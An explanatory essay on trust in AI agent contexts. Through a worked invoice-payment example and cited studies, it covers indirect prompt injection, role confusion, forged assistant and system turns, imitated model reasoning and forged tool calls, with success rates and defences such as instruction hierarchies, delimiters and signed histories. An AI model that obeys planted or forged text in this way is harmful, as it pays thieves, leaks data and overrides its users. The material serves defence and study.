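# Which parts of a language model's context should count as trusted before it acts: earlier turns, approved plans and the model's own replies

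## What is in an agent's context, and how an attacker gets into it

An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that lets it act. The model alone only turns text into more text. The software, called the harness, supplies the model's input and carries out the actions specified in its output, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file, sending a message or paying a bill.

Each action an assistant takes depends on its context, which is all the text the harness gives the model when it produces its next message or action. The context mixes text from the person the assistant works for with text from strangers. Before the assistant sends money or deletes a file, somebody has to decide which parts of the context count as a reason to do it.

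### Turns and tool calls

The harness builds the context from turns and labels each turn with its source. A system turn holds the standing instructions of the operator, the company that set up the assistant. A user turn holds what the person using the assistant typed. An assistant turn holds something the model wrote earlier in the session. A tool turn holds a tool result, which is whatever the harness got back from running a tool, such as a web page, a file or twenty emails.

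The model acts by writing a tool call, a structured request with named arguments. A payment might look like this:

`pay(payee="Supplier", account="B", amount=4200, currency="EUR")`

At that moment no money has moved, because the model has only produced a line of text and a separate program, the harness, has to do the rest. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes the cycle its own agents follow. The harness runs the model on all the input so far, extracts the tool call from the output, executes the call, appends the result to the input, and starts again. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, describes the same pattern under its usual name, ReAct (for "reasoning and acting"), in which the model also writes some intermediate reasoning before each call.

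A tool call is only text until the harness runs it, so a program or a person can still stop it. Every defence that blocks an action before it happens does so between the model writing the call and the harness running it.

The "entire input accumulated so far" includes the model's own replies. If the model drew a conclusion about an email three steps ago, that conclusion is available to it now only as text in an assistant turn, a few lines below the email itself. A false statement that entered at step three is still in the context at step thirty, unless the harness has dropped or summarised that part of the session. By then, the context may contain both the stranger's original statement and the assistant's repetition of it.

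### One sequence of tokens

The harness joins the turns into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it to the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this sequence as a single continuous stream of system instructions, the user's questions, retrieved pages and the model's own reasoning. Lan and colleagues call the effect "context flattening". A stranger's web page enters the same window as the operator's and the user's instructions, which weakens the separation of privilege between them.

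Short tags around each turn mark its source in this stream. A role tag can't enforce privileges the way a processor keeps an unprivileged program out of privileged memory. It is part of the sequence the model reads, and it affects the output only as far as training has taught the model to treat text inside a tool tag as information and text inside a user tag as a request. Developers train models to make this distinction and rank the roles by how much each may command, but how well models learn it varies.

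Ye and colleagues found a way to measure which role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped the same passages of neutral web text in each of five tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag a token was in. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only how the tags affect the activations. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning. With all tags removed, it scored 83%. With the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, it still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, so the style of the writing had outweighed the tag.

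An email assistant faces a different mismatch, in which text inside a tool tag is phrased like a user's request. In one model, the classifier still scored such text as 88% user. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2% where the classifier found the least confusion between roles and 70% where it found the most.

The exact percentages may not hold for the newest systems. Such a classifier needs access to a model's internals, which rules out the leading commercial models, and it measures only indirectly what a network computes. Still, the result is what one would expect, because nothing in a token sequence forces a model to treat a command differently from a quotation of a command.

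### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting instructions or false facts in untrusted content to steer the model. Untrusted content is any text that someone other than the user and the operator could have written or altered. Kurakin and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user is the adversary and tries to get around the model's safeguards. The victim of a prompt injection is usually the user, who may never learn of the attack.

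An attacker needs no access to the assistant. The threat model of Lan and colleagues assumes that an attacker cannot change the agent's code, intercept the user's encrypted traffic or insert messages into the chat history. The attacker can still publish text where a tool will fetch it, and there are many such places. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a command terminal, plants text in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. The user doesn't have to request a page for its text to reach the assistant, because many assistants preview any link that comes up in a conversation, and the preview can bring in metadata that a human visitor never sees.

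Security engineers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program into using its own. The assistant may be entitled to pay bills, for example, and a stranger who is not can get it to pay one by writing text that it reads.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. Most of it reads like ordinary work email. The writer follows up on restructuring materials and lists action items about role descriptions and budgets. Some of these items tell the reader's assistant to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit both to an outside system, which the email presents as a compliance check. The email also says that the assistant "has full authorization" to retrieve and process employee profiles as part of the task.

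OpenAI reports that the email worked 50% of the time in testing, but doesn't give the number of runs. The figure is for one request, in which the user asked the assistant to "do deep research on my emails from today" and to check every source that could supply information about a new employee process. That request requires the assistant to go through the whole day's mail, and it makes an email about employee records look relevant. A narrower request might well have given a lower rate.

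The attack appears to be the one the security firm Radware found in ChatGPT's Deep Research mode. Radware's *ShadowLeak* likewise reports a success rate of roughly half over repeated runs, and says that better wording raised it. The 50% rate describes the system before OpenAI patched the flaw, which it learned of on 18 June 2025 and fixed in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team.

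Whoever wrote the sentence about authorisation had no standing to authorise anything. The sentence could only put a claim of permission into a tool turn, and the model had to decide how much weight to give it. It also didn't look like an attack. OpenAI says that the most effective injections now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into doing what an attacker wants, and that filters which sort incoming text into malicious and harmless usually miss them. Spotting such an email is about as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

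OpenAI therefore also looks at what an attack needs to do damage: a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An assistant that deals with invoices needs both an inbox, which is a source, and a payment tool, which is a sink.

### How often it works in 2026

Models have become much harder to fool since that email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to fool 13 models of the 2025 generation. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, has since worked with British and American government institutes and several AI developers to build a benchmark with 28 new scenarios, which is a good current measure of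 how easily models are fooled.

Anthropic published results on that benchmark in July 2026, in the system card (the safety report released with a model) for Claude Opus 5. The test used 1,130 attacks that had transferred well from one model to another.

| Model | One attempt succeeds | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |

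Anthropic was evaluating its own product against a rival's here. But it ran Claude without additional safeguards and reached the other models through public endpoints that may have had some, so this difference in set-up does not obviously favour Claude.

Testing a model on a fixed set of attacks can overstate its robustness, because the model can learn to recognise familiar attacks without getting better at telling a tool result from a request. To catch this, Kurakin and colleagues used a group of AI agents as the attacker. The agents shared notes and kept rewording the planted text, with up to 320 tries per scenario. Their goal was always to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, so a model could not pass just by recognising that an action such as leaking passwords is harmful. Of the seven models tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacker most often, in 66%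 of scenarios. Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, did so in 1%.

That does not mean that a third of attacks on a Gemini assistant succeed, because the team had switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, and few real attackers get 320 tries at a copy of their victim's set-up. Such defences can help a great deal. In Anthropic's own browser test, professional red-teamers' attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 11 of 129 scenarios without added safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on.

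For a leading model in late 2026, attack success rates range from 0.2% for a single stock attack to about a third for a persistent attacker who tailors the text. Cheaper models do worse. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average against the 19 models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, many of them small or old. Nobody reports a rate of zero in every test, and Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that OpenAI thinks some of these attacks are likely to persist. A designer therefore has to assume that planted text will sometimes succeed.

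These numbers also leave out slower attacks, because both Dziemian and colleagues and Kurakin and colleagues count only what the model does in the turn directly after the planted text. In one of the contest's scenarios, a user asks for urgent emails, and a spoofed marketing message gets the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The harm is done within that turn, and the user sees a normal summary. But an assistant that handles money will often report back and ask for approval first. The planted text can then make its way into the assistant's reply and be approved by the user before anything irreversible happens.

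### Maya's invoices

Maya has an assistant that can read her email and make payments from her business account. Here is one morning's session, without the operator's opening system turn.

| Turn | Marked as | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | user | Maya asks the assistant to deal with this month's supplier invoices. |
| T2 | assistant | The assistant calls a tool to read her inbox. |
| T3 | tool | The result contains her recent emails. One of them is planted, and gives "new bank details" for a supplier: account B. |
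| T4 | assistant | The assistant reports the new details as fact and proposes a three-step plan: match the invoices to the orders, pay the supplier 4,200 euros, file the paperwork. |
| T5 | user | Maya writes "Looks good, go ahead". |
| T6 | assistant | The assistant proposes a tool call that pays 4,200 euros to account B. |

Every mark in the middle column is correct. Nobody forged a turn, and Maya did write T5. The planted email in T3 announces that a supplier has changed banks, as real suppliers do, and contains no command. OpenAI and Anthropic both define prompt injection in terms of instructions, and a filter that looks for instructions to an assistant would find none in T3.

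The harness has received T6 but has not yet run it. T1 is Maya's own request, but it names no supplier, sum or account. T2 only reads. Account B comes from T3, an email that a thief wrote. In T4 the assistant repeats the thief's claim in its own words, which may be all that Maya read. T5 is a clear yes from Maya, the only person entitled to give it, but it answers a message that the thief helped shape. Which of T1 to T5 authorises T6?

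## Three meanings of trusted: authority, authenticity and integrity

Which of Maya's turns authorises the payment depends on what "trusted" means, and people use the word for three things. Authority is the standing to give instructions or permission. Authenticity is whether a turn came from the source named in its mark. Integrity is how free a text is of influence from untrusted content. The three don't go together in Maya's session, but they usually do in a chat with one person and no tools, which may be why one word has served for all of them.

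| Turn | Authority | Authentic? | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, Maya's request | Yes | Yes | High |
| T2, the call to read her inbox | None | Yes | High, since the model had seen only the operator's instructions and T1 |
| T3, the emails | None | Yes, as output of the mail tool | Low |
| T4, the report and plan | None of its own | Yes | Low, since the model wrote it after reading T3 |
| T5, "Looks good, go ahead" | Yes | Yes | Her own words, about a low-integrity plan |

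T4 is the hardest to classify. It passes a check for forgery, but an assistant can't give itself permission to spend Maya's money, and T3 had already influenced what the assistant wrote. A developer worried about forgery would therefore be right to call T4 trusted, even though one worried about influence would be right to call it untrusted.

Authenticity also covers only a turn's immediate source. The mark on T3 shows that the mail tool returned it, so T3 is authentic even though it contains a planted email falsely presented as coming from a supplier.

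### Who may give orders

Of the three meanings, model developers have written most about authority. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, every instruction has a level, and higher levels override lower ones. A few root rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, developer messages (where Maya's operator would put its instructions), the user's messages, and guidelines that context alone can override. The bottom level, "No Authority", covers assistant messages, tool messages, and quoted text and attachments in anyone's message.

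Under this ranking, T1 and T5 can instruct the assistant, and T2, T3 and T4 cannot. If the email in T3 had contained an order to pay, the model should have treated the order as a fact about the email. OpenAI also wants the model's own earlier messages to have no effect on how it interprets higher-level principles, so the model should also disregard a looser policy on payments if T4 had announced one.

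However, users can give a tool result some of their authority. Someone who asks a coding assistant to build a feature normally wants it to follow the conventions in the project's README, even though the file arrives as a tool result. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe this as implicit authority, which a relevant tool output may have when following it fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The amount depends on the source. An instruction file in the project folder should get more authority than a stray text file among the downloads, and a random web page should get none.

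T1 arguably lends authority in this way. Maya asked the assistant to deal with her invoices, so she presumably wants it to act on the sums and due dates in them. It is much less clear that she wants it to act on an email that changes where the money goes. OpenAI wants the model to ask first when a user might have intended an instruction but following it could do serious harm. If this is such a case, the assistant had already gone wrong at T4, when it reported the new bank details as fact instead of asking Maya about them.

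A user turn can contain text without authority too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for a summary. The last line of the pasted text is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them. The whole message is correctly marked as coming from the user, but the user probably never read that line. The model should write the summary and ask whether the user meant to give that instruction.

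These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI's revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 dealt mainly with other matters, such as teenage users. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and revised the guidance on side effects, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a service that collects such announcements. The announcement mentions no change to the order of authority, though some of the wording may well have changed.

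Anthropic takes a similar position. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 uses "principals" for those whose instructions count, namely Anthropic, operators and users. Claude should treat instructions from anyone or anything else, including documents, search results and tool outputs, as information to consider when deciding how to carry out its principals' wishes.

Anthropic also covers approvals that another agent passes on. Suppose Maya's assistant hands the payment to a second agent and tells it that Maya has agreed. If the assistant could not have approved the payment itself, the second agent should treat the message as a report that an approval exists, and check it against other information before doing anything consequential. Passing an approval down a chain of agents can't broaden it. OpenAI similarly requires that only the original user or developer can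 widen what an assistant may do, and that any agent the assistant delegates to works under the same limits.

Both documents describe behaviour the companies train for, and OpenAI concedes that its production models don't fully show it yet. The bigger problem for Maya is that a rule about who may give instructions doesn't settle which facts to believe, and account B reached the assistant as a fact. A model could treat T3 purely as information, as both companies want, and still pay the thief because the information is false.

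### What influenced the text

Computer security had a way of thinking about this long before language models. In a 1977 report for MITRE, an American research organisation, Kenneth Biba ranked the programs and files on a computer by integrity and proposed policies to stop low-ranked data from corrupting high-ranked data. Under his low-water-mark policy, a program that reads a file drops to the file's level if that is lower than its own, and from then on it can't change anything that ranks above it. Put simply, an output ranks no higher than its lowest input. If I(x) is the integrity level of a text x, and a program produces an output y from inputs x₁ to xₙ, then

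$$I(y) \le \min\big(I(x_1), \ldots, I(x_n)\big)$$

The inputs to T4 are T1, T2, T3 and the operator's instructions. All of them rank high except T3, so T4 ranks low, and so does T6. If the payment tool accepts only high-integrity calls, T6 doesn't run. The level depends only on the inputs, not on how the assistant phrased T4 or whether the planted email looked suspicious.

A low integrity level means only that nobody with the standing to vouch for a text has done so yet. The text may still be true. A supplier's genuine email about a change of bank gets the same level as the thief's, because a stranger could have written either. Maya could vouch for account B by calling the supplier on a number she already had. Security engineers call this endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat low-integrity data as fit for a trusted use. It is less clear whether "Looks good, go ahead" counts as endorsement,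 because she may have read only T4, which gave her no reason to call the supplier.

Biba's rule can also rank too much content low. If the harness applies it to whole turns, everything the assistant writes after T3 ranks low for the rest of the session, including a payment to a landlord whose account number Maya typed in herself. Systems that track labels on individual values instead of whole turns can avoid some of this.

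The confused deputy problem involves both integrity and authority. It takes its name from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy, who described a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell it which file to use for debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

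The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular write. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it, so that users can pass the compiler only files they may use themselves.

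Maya's assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because its permission to pay comes from Maya and the account number comes from the thief. If the harness checks only whether the assistant may use the payment tool, T6 passes. To block T6, it would also have to check who supplied each argument of the call.

### Do models respect role marks?

Rules about authority help only as far as models follow them. Training models to do so dates to 2024, when Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which teaches a model to rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) describes later work: tests of how models resolve conflicts between roles, a larger training set aimed at leading models, and a version of the hierarchy for agents with many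 more levels.

Gros and Gleave also tested the hierarchy in practice. If models give tool results the least authority, a developer should be able to make any untrusted text safer by presenting it as a tool result. They tried this on models that grade other models' answers. The untrusted text is the answer being graded, and an attacker wants it to pass without having solved anything. They presented the answer through a mock tool call, in which an assistant turn appears to request the answer, though the model never did, and a tool turn then supplies it.

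They compared five arrangements of the same material on seven models. An attacking model got seven rounds to improve a single piece of text that had to work on every question, and the researchers then tried its best attempt on 60 new questions. They repeated this 18 times for each combination of model and arrangement, with three different attackers. These are the average success rates for four of the models when grading school mathematics:

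| Where the untrusted answer goes | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user turn, together with the grading instructions | 28% | 58% | 43% | 48% |
| User turn, with the instructions in a system turn | 43% | 66% | 57% | 26% |
| Mock tool result | 60% | 91% | 91% | 53% |
| User turn, plus a warning not to trust the answer | 2% | 36% | 52% | 34% |
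| Mock tool result, plus the same kind of warning | 63% | 28% | 85% | 15% |

The tool result was usually the most dangerous place to put the answer being graded, although the researchers had expected it to be the safest. Across all models and three grading tasks, they made 60 comparisons between an arrangement with the mock tool and one without. The mock tool clearly raised the attacker's success in 29 comparisons, clearly lowered it in one, and made no clear difference in the other 30. For GPT-5.4, a warning almost eliminated successful attacks when the answer was in a user turn but had no effect when it was in a tool result.

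The successful attacks suggest why. They typically repeated the desired verdict and claimed either that an earlier check had confirmed the answer or that the grader had orders to pass it. Gros and Gleave suspect that models learn in training to believe tool results, because the output of a calculation or a good search engine is usually the most reliable information in the context. If they are right, tool turns have low authority but high credibility. That combination makes sense for a calculator but is bad for an inbox, because the model would tend to believe false statements like the one the thief made about account B.

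The exact numbers may not apply to other tasks, models or settings. The effect was strongest in mathematics, where the grader must judge an answer right or wrong. When the grader had to choose the better of two answers, most attacks failed under every arrangement. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, and when the team replayed the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with moderate reasoning, success against the mock tool fell from 97% to 27%. An older and much smaller test of the same idea on GPT-4o mini found a success rate of only 1%, though it used a simple, untuned attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since, and grading an answer is a different task from running an inbox. Still, a developer can't assume that moving untrusted text into a tool turn makes it safer, because it did not in about half of these comparisons.

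Ye and colleagues locate the problem earlier, in how models recognise roles. Their classifier labelled user-style text inside a tool tag as user text. They found this confusion in all four open models they tested, which ranged from 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the classifier scored the text as at least 76% user in each.

An attacker can imitate the model as well as the user. In one experiment, an agent with access to a secret file had to summarise a web page containing a planted command to upload the file. The command alone worked in 0% to 2% of attempts on most models. When the page also contained a passage that imitated the model's private reasoning and justified the upload, the command worked in 56% to 70% of attempts.

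A model that took the passage for outside text would presumably have weighed its argument. In a related chat experiment, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Style mattered far more, since success fell from 61% to 10% when Ye and colleagues had another model rephrase the passages to keep the argument but no longer sound like the target model's typical reasoning. Stating that the user wrote a text can also be enough to make a model represent it as user text. The team framed one command in 212 ways and ranked the framings by how strongly the model represented the command as user text. Only 24% of the framings stated that the user had written it, but they made up the entire top 5%.

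Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injection mostly by recognising familiar attacks, and that a lasting defence needs models that perceive roles correctly. That seems right for planted commands, but such a defence would do little for Maya, because T4 is not a case of role confusion. The thief's claim appears inside a genuine assistant tag, in the assistant's own style. A model that perceived roles perfectly would correctly identify T4 as its own earlier reply.

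### Training the boundary

Developers can also try to make the marks stronger. The earlier methods StruQ and SecAlign retrain a model to respect a fixed boundary between instructions and data. *LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and trains only the marks, called learnable trust-boundary delimiters.

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Zhao and colleagues added four new tokens to mark the beginning and end of the trusted instruction and of the untrusted data, and adjusted only the embeddings of those four tokens. They trained on about 51,000 ordinary tasks, with instructions planted in up to half of them. The training rewarded the answer the model gives without an attack and penalised the answer the attack would otherwise have produced.

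On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the success rate of the most effective of three attacks fell from 74.5% to zero on one benchmark. On another, where each example has its own planted instruction, the rate fell from 75% to 2%. Full retraining with StruQ lowered it further, to 0.2%, but made ordinary answers somewhat worse. The position of the tokens mattered a great deal. In a simpler version of the training, attacks on the first benchmark succeeded 23.1% of the time when all four tokens were at the start of the input, and 0.5% when they were at the boundaries. So the model seems to have learned something about where the data begins and ends.

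The team also tested attacks that put fake delimiters in the data, which succeeded in at most 0.5% of cases. The same five patterns of fake delimiter had appeared in training, though, so the test doesn't show how well the marks would work against a new pattern. All four models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each task consisted of one instruction and one block of data.

A developer using these delimiters would have to decide where to put T4, the assistant's own plan, since it is neither an instruction from Maya nor a document from outside. Putting it in the trusted region would also mark account B as trusted, but if it goes in the data region, the assistant may stop treating the plan as something to carry out. Even a perfect boundary around T3 would only have stopped the model from following instructions in the email, which contained none.

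### What a role mark can secure

A role mark is most reliable when code outside the model checks it. The harness records which channel each turn came through, and ordinary code can act on that record without judging the text's style. For example, it can count something as an approval only if it arrived in a user turn. The sentence in the 2025 email that claimed "full authorization" would fail this test however convincing it sounded, as long as nobody can forge a user turn.

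Inside the model, the same mark is only one influence, and a text's style, position or unsupported claims can outweigh it. That may be enough for an assistant that only summarises documents, but not for one that makes payments or deletes files.

A role mark doesn't show whether a turn has integrity, however well the model respects the mark. T2 and T4 are both authentic and both marked "assistant", but the model wrote T2 before it had read anything from a stranger and T4 afterwards. The harness can tell them apart only if it also records what the model had read by the time it wrote each one.

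## Forged turns: did the user or the assistant really say this?

Code that accepts approvals only from user turns relies on the role marks being correct. In Maya's session they are. But suppose she had distrusted the plan in T4 and closed the window without answering, and someone else had then added T5, "Looks good, go ahead", to the history. The model would get the same tokens as before, so it couldn't tell from them that Maya hadn't written T5, and it would have the same reason to propose the payment.

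### Who holds the history

A model needs the whole context every time it runs, and most providers leave it to the caller to supply it. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes such interfaces as stateless because the caller resends the full history with every request. This design scales well and saves the provider the considerable cost of storing every customer's conversations.

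The caller supplies the whole history, including the role marks, so whoever holds it can rewrite any of it. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), a post that accompanies the paper, names ChatGPT and Copilot as products that avoid the problem by keeping the conversation on their own servers. When another company builds a product on a stateless interface, its developers choose where to keep the history, which may be their own server, a saved file, a database that several programs can write to, or the user's browser.

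### Eight thousand websites

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 third-party plugins that add a chatbot to a website, and found them on 10,417 sites in a web crawl from August 2024. Three of the plugins hold the conversation in a continuous connection. The other 14 send ordinary web requests, which are stateless, so each plugin needs somewhere to keep the history. Eight of them keep some or all of it in the visitor's browser and send it with each new message. None of the eight checks whether the history has been altered. About 8,000 sites used these eight plugins.

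A visitor to one of these sites can edit the chatbot's earlier replies or invent new ones. Seven of the eight plugins also let the visitor add a system turn, which the model treats as further instructions from the operator. The site's owner would see no sign of this in any of the plugins' dashboards.

Kaya and colleagues tested the most popular plugin on 300 live sites by asking each chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites. It worked on 56% after a forged system turn and on 55% after a forged assistant turn.

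They then ran controlled tests on 11 commercial models. Overall, forging made the chatbots three to eight times as likely to do something that the operator had not intended. One test comes close to Maya's problem. The chatbot had a tool for notifying staff about certain topics, and the attacker tried to make it post a link of the attacker's choice in a channel that the whole organisation reads. These are the results for three of the models, over 30 runs for each way of delivering the attacker's text:

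| Model | Text in an ordinary user turn | Text in a forged assistant turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro misused the tool whether the request was in a user turn or a forged assistant turn, so forging gave the attacker no advantage. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 resisted every attempt in a user turn, but a forged assistant turn worked on GPT-4.1 most of the time and on Claude Sonnet 4 every time. Training had presumably made both models cautious about user requests, but this helped little when the request appeared to come from the model itself.

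All of these models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may well resist forged turns better. But the flaw is in the plugins, so a better model doesn't remove it. After Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw, the developer of the most popular plugin, which ran on about half of the affected sites, fixed it. The second most popular plugin remained open to forged turns and only gained a warning in its logs.

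### Invented replies and invented tool calls

Russinovich and Salem studied forgery as a way around a model's safety training. The user adds an invented assistant turn in which the assistant seems to have begun discussing a forbidden subject and offers to continue. The user then accepts the offer. Of the 18 models they tested, only the two Llama 2 models resisted on every task. This count favors the attack, because the researchers tried each task up to five times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. The models also all date from early 2025 or before.

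The trick bears on Maya's case, though she is not attacking her own assistant, because of how it uses the word "yes". A short acceptance has almost no content of its own, so the model takes it as consent to whatever the previous assistant turn proposed. A thief who could edit Maya's history would therefore not need to forge T5. He could wait until she had approved an honest plan and then change the account number in T4. A defence that protects only the user's turns would not prevent this.

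A forger may be able to make an agent act without going through the model. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, guidance for developers building agents with the Strands toolkit, warns that a history can contain tool calls and tool results as well as text. In the Python version, if the last message in a supplied history is a tool call, the agent runs that tool on its next invocation without first calling the model. Whoever wrote the message therefore chooses the tool and its arguments. If Maya's assistant worked this way and accepted a history from outside, a thief could append T6 and would not need the planted email, the plan or the approval. Training the model to resist prompt injection would not prevent this, because the tool call would run without the model.

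Strands Agents advises developers to build the history only from their own application, or from storage that only the application can write to. A developer who must accept a history from elsewhere should remove tool calls from the end of it. The code has to repeat this until the final message contains none, because deleting one message can leave another tool call at the end. This prevents a forged call there from reaching the tool directly. The model still reads forged text and forged tool results earlier in the history, so a false bank notice there could still lead it to propose the payment itself.

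### Genuine messages with the wrong mark

A turn can also carry a false mark even when nobody forged it, because the harness assigns the marks and can get them wrong. Seven of the plugins in the chatbot study put text retrieved from the website, which may include customer reviews, into system turns. When Kaya and colleagues checked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin, 13 of the chatbots could give details from reviews. A customer's review could therefore reach the model with the operator's authority.

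Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar problem with the user's authority. It can receive messages while the user is away, for example from a scheduled task or a webhook (a message another program sends over the web when something happens). Anthropic's *Channels reference* shows how to build a receiver that lets any program able to send a web request push events into a session.

Until June 2026, Claude Code treated deliveries from scheduled tasks and webhooks as keyboard input. In auto mode, where a classifier checks actions that might otherwise wait for the user, such a delivery could approve a pending action. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.183 by classifying the deliveries as task notifications, which can no longer approve pending actions.

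If Maya's assistant had had the same flaw, it could have mistaken a routine reminder that arrived just after T4 for her answer. A forgery check would have found nothing wrong, because the reminder would have come from a legitimate program with its text unaltered. The flaw was treating everything that arrived through that route as something a person had typed.

A later release, version 2.1.205, changed notices about background tasks to state that no human input has occurred. Anthropic added this to prevent Claude from acting on fabricated approvals in the transcript. This fix is weaker than the one in June because it relies on the model to heed a statement in its context, whereas the June fix changed how the harness classifies the message. The same release added a rule in auto mode against tampering with the files that store a session's transcript. Without such a rule, an agent that can edit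 files on the user's computer might be able to add a fake approval to the transcript.

The remaining case is messages between agents. A user may run several Claude Code sessions at once, and one session can send text to another. Anthropic's *v2.1.166*, released on 6 June 2026, stopped these messages from carrying the user's authority. The receiving session refuses permission requests that another session relays, and auto mode blocks them.

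Anthropic's *Cross-session messaging* sets out the current rules for messages between Claude Code sessions. Claude Code tells the receiving model that the message came from another session. The message can't answer a permission prompt, and a command inside it stays plain text. If the request needs a permission that the receiving session lacks, the user sees the usual prompt. Claude Code enforces these limits in code, but it relies only on an instruction to stop the model from changing its permission settings at another session's request.

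Claude Code also restricts who can send such a message. On macOS and Linux, only programs running under the same user account can send one to a session, and on Windows a sender must first present a key that only that account can read. This keeps out other people on a shared computer. It does not show that the user wrote the message, and Claude Code does not treat it as proof that they did.

The reverse confusion is also possible, because a person's words can arrive in a tool turn. When Claude asks the user a question through a tool, the answer comes back as that tool's result. In cloud sessions of Anthropic's Cowork product, a hook (a script that runs at a set point in a session) could replace that answer, or a plan returned at the end of planning, before Claude read it. Anthropic (2026) removed both abilities on 9 November, so Claude now reads the originals.

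### Keeping or signing the record

The simplest remedy for forgery is to keep the history on a server that the user and other outsiders can't write to. The client then sends only the new message, which the server adds to its own copy. An operator like Maya's, with one conversation per customer to store, should be able to afford this. It costs more for a provider with millions of callers, and Russinovich and Salem consider signatures the more scalable choice.

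Signatures let the caller store the history but not change it undetected. The server uses a secret key to compute a short code for each turn, and checks the codes when the caller sends the history back. A plain hash would not be enough, because anyone can compute one from the text, so a forger could change the text and replace the hash to match.

Signing each turn separately would still let a forger rearrange them. Maya may have typed "Looks good, go ahead" last month about a different plan, and the signature on that turn would remain valid if someone moved it below T4. To prevent this, the code for each turn can also cover the code before it. If K is the secret key and turn i has a role and a text, then

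$$s_i = \mathrm{MAC}_K(s_{i-1}, \mathrm{role}_i, \mathrm{text}_i)$$

where MAC (message authentication code) is a function that nobody can compute without K, and s₀ identifies the session. Changing the account number in T4 would make s₄ wrong. Last month's approval would fail as well, because its code covers a different preceding turn.

Such a chain doesn't show that a history is up to date. Someone could resend the genuine history ending in T5 and perhaps get the assistant to pay the same 4,200 euros again. So the server still has to store something, such as the latest code in each session or the payments it has already made.

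The codes protect only the turns they cover. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, computes a hash for each prompt from its content, origin and other metadata, and lets developers reject any prompt whose hash is wrong. In its example of an email assistant, the user's turn has a hash but the assistant's reply doesn't. If a developer copied that arrangement, a thief could rewrite T4 without changing T5.

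Anthropic already signs one part of Claude's output, the reasoning, which Claude's interface returns to the caller in encrypted thinking blocks. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, each block's signature shows that Claude generated it. Anthropic has since added a check that the block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed.

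This ties a piece of reasoning to its history much as the chain above does, but for another purpose. Anthropic says people alter these requests to carry out illicit distillation, meaning training one model on another's output without permission. The check depends on the caller returning the thinking blocks. Anthropic lets callers omit them in conversations without tools, and the check presumably has nothing to compare when the history contains none.

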